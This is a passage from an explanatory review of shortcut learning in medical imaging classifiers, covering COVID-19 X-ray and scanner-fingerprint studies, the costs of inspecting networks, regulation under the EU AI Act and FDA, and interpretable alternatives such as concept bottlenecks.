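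The team used edited images to measure the effect of a single cue in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. One negative X-ray had log odds of −13.86, or about one chance in a million. With the marker from a positive X-ray, its log odds rose to −0.01, or almost exactly even. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77. This raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, a large relative change that would not normally change the diagnosis.

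*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* concludes that hospitals should require explanation methods before using such networks, but the case supports a weaker claim. Of the five tools, only the attribution maps used the classifier's internal computations, and the external test had already shown that the networks were unfit for use. Averaging the X-rays from each source revealed the different markers without any network.

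Testing a network on data from new hospitals can miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both the original and the new hospitals, a network could gain accuracy by recognising a patient's sex, and this would also raise its score on the external test.

Looking at a few maps might not have been enough either. Janizek said in a 2021 article from the Allen School, the computer-science school where the team worked, that such a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many. DeGrave thought clinical use of these networks was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

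*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked collections of X-rays using classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check covers only the shortcuts that the classifiers test for.

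### Scanner fingerprints in a 2026 study

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue produces as it absorbs the light. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied four scanners of the same model. Differences in the scanners' noise, laser energy and sensor faults left traces in the images. The team corrected the images from two of the scanners, but a CNN could still tell the two apart perfectly.

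They then trained CNNs to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, using images from 295 people. Some training sets had no link between scanner and diagnosis, and others had a strong one. The phi coefficient measures this link. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of patients imaged on scanners 1 and 2, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of healthy people, then

$$\varphi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

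With 75 patients and 25 healthy people on one scanner, and the reverse on the other, $\varphi$ has a magnitude of 0.5. A CNN trained with a link of this strength between scanner and diagnosis did well on test images with the same link, but its AUC dropped as the link weakened and then reversed. A CNN trained without the link performed consistently on all the test sets. Bias was already evident at 0.25, or about 62 patients on one scanner and 38 on the other in the same example. Differences of that size can easily arise when hospitals pool their data.

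A variant of Grad-CAM showed which parts of the image the networks relied on. Without the link, the maps highlighted tissue in the centre of the image. With a stronger link, the highlighted regions shifted towards areas above the skin, which contain no sign of disease, and finally towards an arc that matched one scanner's noise.

Bender and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer's activity depended on the scanner and on the diagnosis. Early layers depended on the scanner in every network, including the one trained without the link, whose answers did not differ significantly between scanners. In that network, dependence on the diagnosis grew in deeper layers and overtook dependence on the scanner. Finding a "scanner" unit in an early layer therefore would not have shown that the network's answer depended on it.

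The team deliberately varied the link, and the two scanners were different versions of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how often deployed networks have this fault.

### Labour and the lack of a pass mark

One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study detected smiles in videos of drivers. Its engineers found heat maps useful on very small datasets, where they could see why the network had falsely detected a smile, but they could not do this for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps gave no useful information, and sorting them into groups would still have required people to label each group.

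Computing time can also be an obstacle. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions, which identify the training examples behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them. In the COVID-19 audit, each image generator took about a week to train on one graphics processor, compared with five hours for a classifier. Automatic labelling, as in SemanticLens, greatly reduces the effort of surveying thousands of units, but a person still has to decide which labels describe legitimate evidence and test the suspicious ones.

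Internal inspection also has no agreed end point. A developer can set an accuracy target in advance. For example, one Japanese product, which searches a hospital's records for similar cases, had to reach 70% in a test with 30 cases. There is no comparable limit on how many suspicious units a network may have, or how much of a heat map may lie outside the lungs. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not checked whether explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

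Four FDA scientists have proposed a way to evaluate explanations. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, suggest a scorecard with four criteria:

- Consistency: similar images should produce similar explanations.
- Plausibility: the explanation should agree with what an expert would point to.
- Fidelity: the explanation should match how the model actually reached its answer.
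- Usefulness: the explanation should help people perform their task.

One study tested two heat-map methods on a network that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the maps, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. One method was also much better than the other at highlighting the lesion.

The scorecard standardises reporting but sets no minimum score. Plausibility also has the same weakness as a map's overlap with the object, because a map that correctly exposes a shortcut scores low.

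### Accuracy as the target

Training rewards correct answers, whatever evidence they are based on. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) quotes Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University: "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

Removing a shortcut may lower a model's measured accuracy. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, AUC on X-rays from the training hospitals was much higher when the hospital an X-ray came from strongly predicted the disease. A team that fixed this problem would see its main score fall, and only a test at another hospital would show the benefit. Publishing incentives also discourage this work. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek observes that researchers tend to promote new architectures, although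 his team found that better data made much more difference.

### Models without access to their weights

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't compute gradients or look at units, because the manufacturer keeps the weights. Evidence that this prevents inspections is mostly indirect. According to Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek had to rebuild the COVID-19 networks because researchers had published instructions for making them instead of the trained networks. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce different networks. The team made hundreds to cover this variation, but did not examine the originals.

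*From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* (2026), a review of AI for dental images, found that only a minority of studies had released their code, data or trained models. Reasons for withholding them included patient privacy and commercial ownership. Formal explanation methods were also uncommon.

Lack of access explains why buyers and outside researchers don't inspect units, but not why a manufacturer wouldn't. A hospital that can't see the weights can still check the product by covering part of an image, swapping a marker or testing it on its own patients.

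### Weak evidence of benefit

Developers may reasonably doubt that inspection will find anything. In the study with 200 people, only those who had TCAV and a warning about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found low satisfaction with explanation methods in interviews with practitioners who work with text rather than image models.

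Doctors also seem to gain little from the maps. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that clinicians find heat maps of heart recordings somewhat helpful for their confidence, but seldom change how they treat a patient because of them. Extra confidence is useful only if the network is reliable. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists performed worse when the computer's marks on their images were deliberately misplaced.

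Other evidence is more favourable. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. People who had good experiences may have been more willing to take part, and some may have misread the explanations they found helpful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points to research that uses a network's internal activity to predict its errors on unfamiliar data. These predictions can be checked against the errors that occur, so they measure benefit better than users' opinions do.

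### What the law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not require AI models to be explainable, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025). Regulators instead rely mainly on performance tests and documents about the development process.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. Manufacturers will have to show appropriate accuracy and robustness, allow for human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The Act's text on these duties does not mention units, feature maps or attribution maps. The duties were not yet in force for medical devices in December 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. The Act's bans on certain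 uses of AI have applied since February 2025, but they do not concern how a developer checks a diagnostic network.

*The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a right to an explanation for people who receive decisions based on an AI system's output. Under the Act, this right applies to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not to most diagnostic devices. It concerns the system's role in a decision, which an organisation can explain without inspecting the network's internals.

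In the United States, the most common route to market for a medical device requires evidence that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, which *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) describes as guidance for developing safe and effective products. The principles are not binding. They include considering whether people can interpret a model's output, but not inspecting its internals. Aviation guidance goes further and calls for explanations, but it still lets developers choose the method.

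A manufacturer can therefore meet its current legal duties without looking at a feature map. A rule that only required heat maps might not help much, because a company could comply using a method that fails the randomisation checks. Some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had already seen explanations become a formality.

### When leaving it out can be reasonable

A developer with a limited budget may do better to spend it on data and external tests. An external test measures the outcome that matters to patients and has an agreed measure of success. In both medical cases, tests on the right images exposed the faults without any attribution map. Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a network. Unberath's group and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, which examines the training data instead of the network. In a set of medical images, it identified image height and width and the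 year of collection as the greatest risks.

But the test images have to differ from the training images in the right way. Testing at a second hospital would not reveal that a network relies on recognising the scanner if that hospital also uses one scanner for its sickest patients. The melanoma detector's test set contained no melanomas with plasters, so no score on it could have shown that the detector might miss them. Inspection is most useful here for choosing what to test next.

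Cynthia Rudin of Duke University raised a more fundamental objection in 2019, arguing that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A post-hoc explanation that matched the network perfectly would be as complicated as the network, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the computation itself.

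A concept bottleneck applies this idea to images. One part of the network, $g$, estimates concepts that experts have chosen, and a simple second part, $f$, computes the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray by adding 1 point for bone spurs and 2 for a narrowed joint. It detects the spurs but misses the narrowing, so its grade is 1. A doctor who sees the narrowing can correct that concept, which raises the grade to 3. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Koh and colleagues in which such corrections significantly improved predictions for knee arthritis. It also notes that experts have to define and label the concepts, which often do not transfer to another task or even another dataset.

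*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) argues that transparent models usually perform worse on complex images. Its examples are linear regression and decision trees, so the argument is weaker against concept bottlenecks, which still use a deep network to find the concepts. Rudin herself co-authored *Position*, which says that interpretable models are preferable where feasible but many modern models have no known interpretable version.

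An interpretable final step also leaves the first part of the network unexplained. The company that filmed drivers used a similar design to detect drowsiness, in which separate deep networks detected signs such as closed eyes and yawns and a simple model combined the results. But when the company trained a network to detect raised cheeks, the network relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. A concept labelled "raised cheeks" would have looked reasonable in the final step, and the engineers found the fault only by checking which part of the face the network used.
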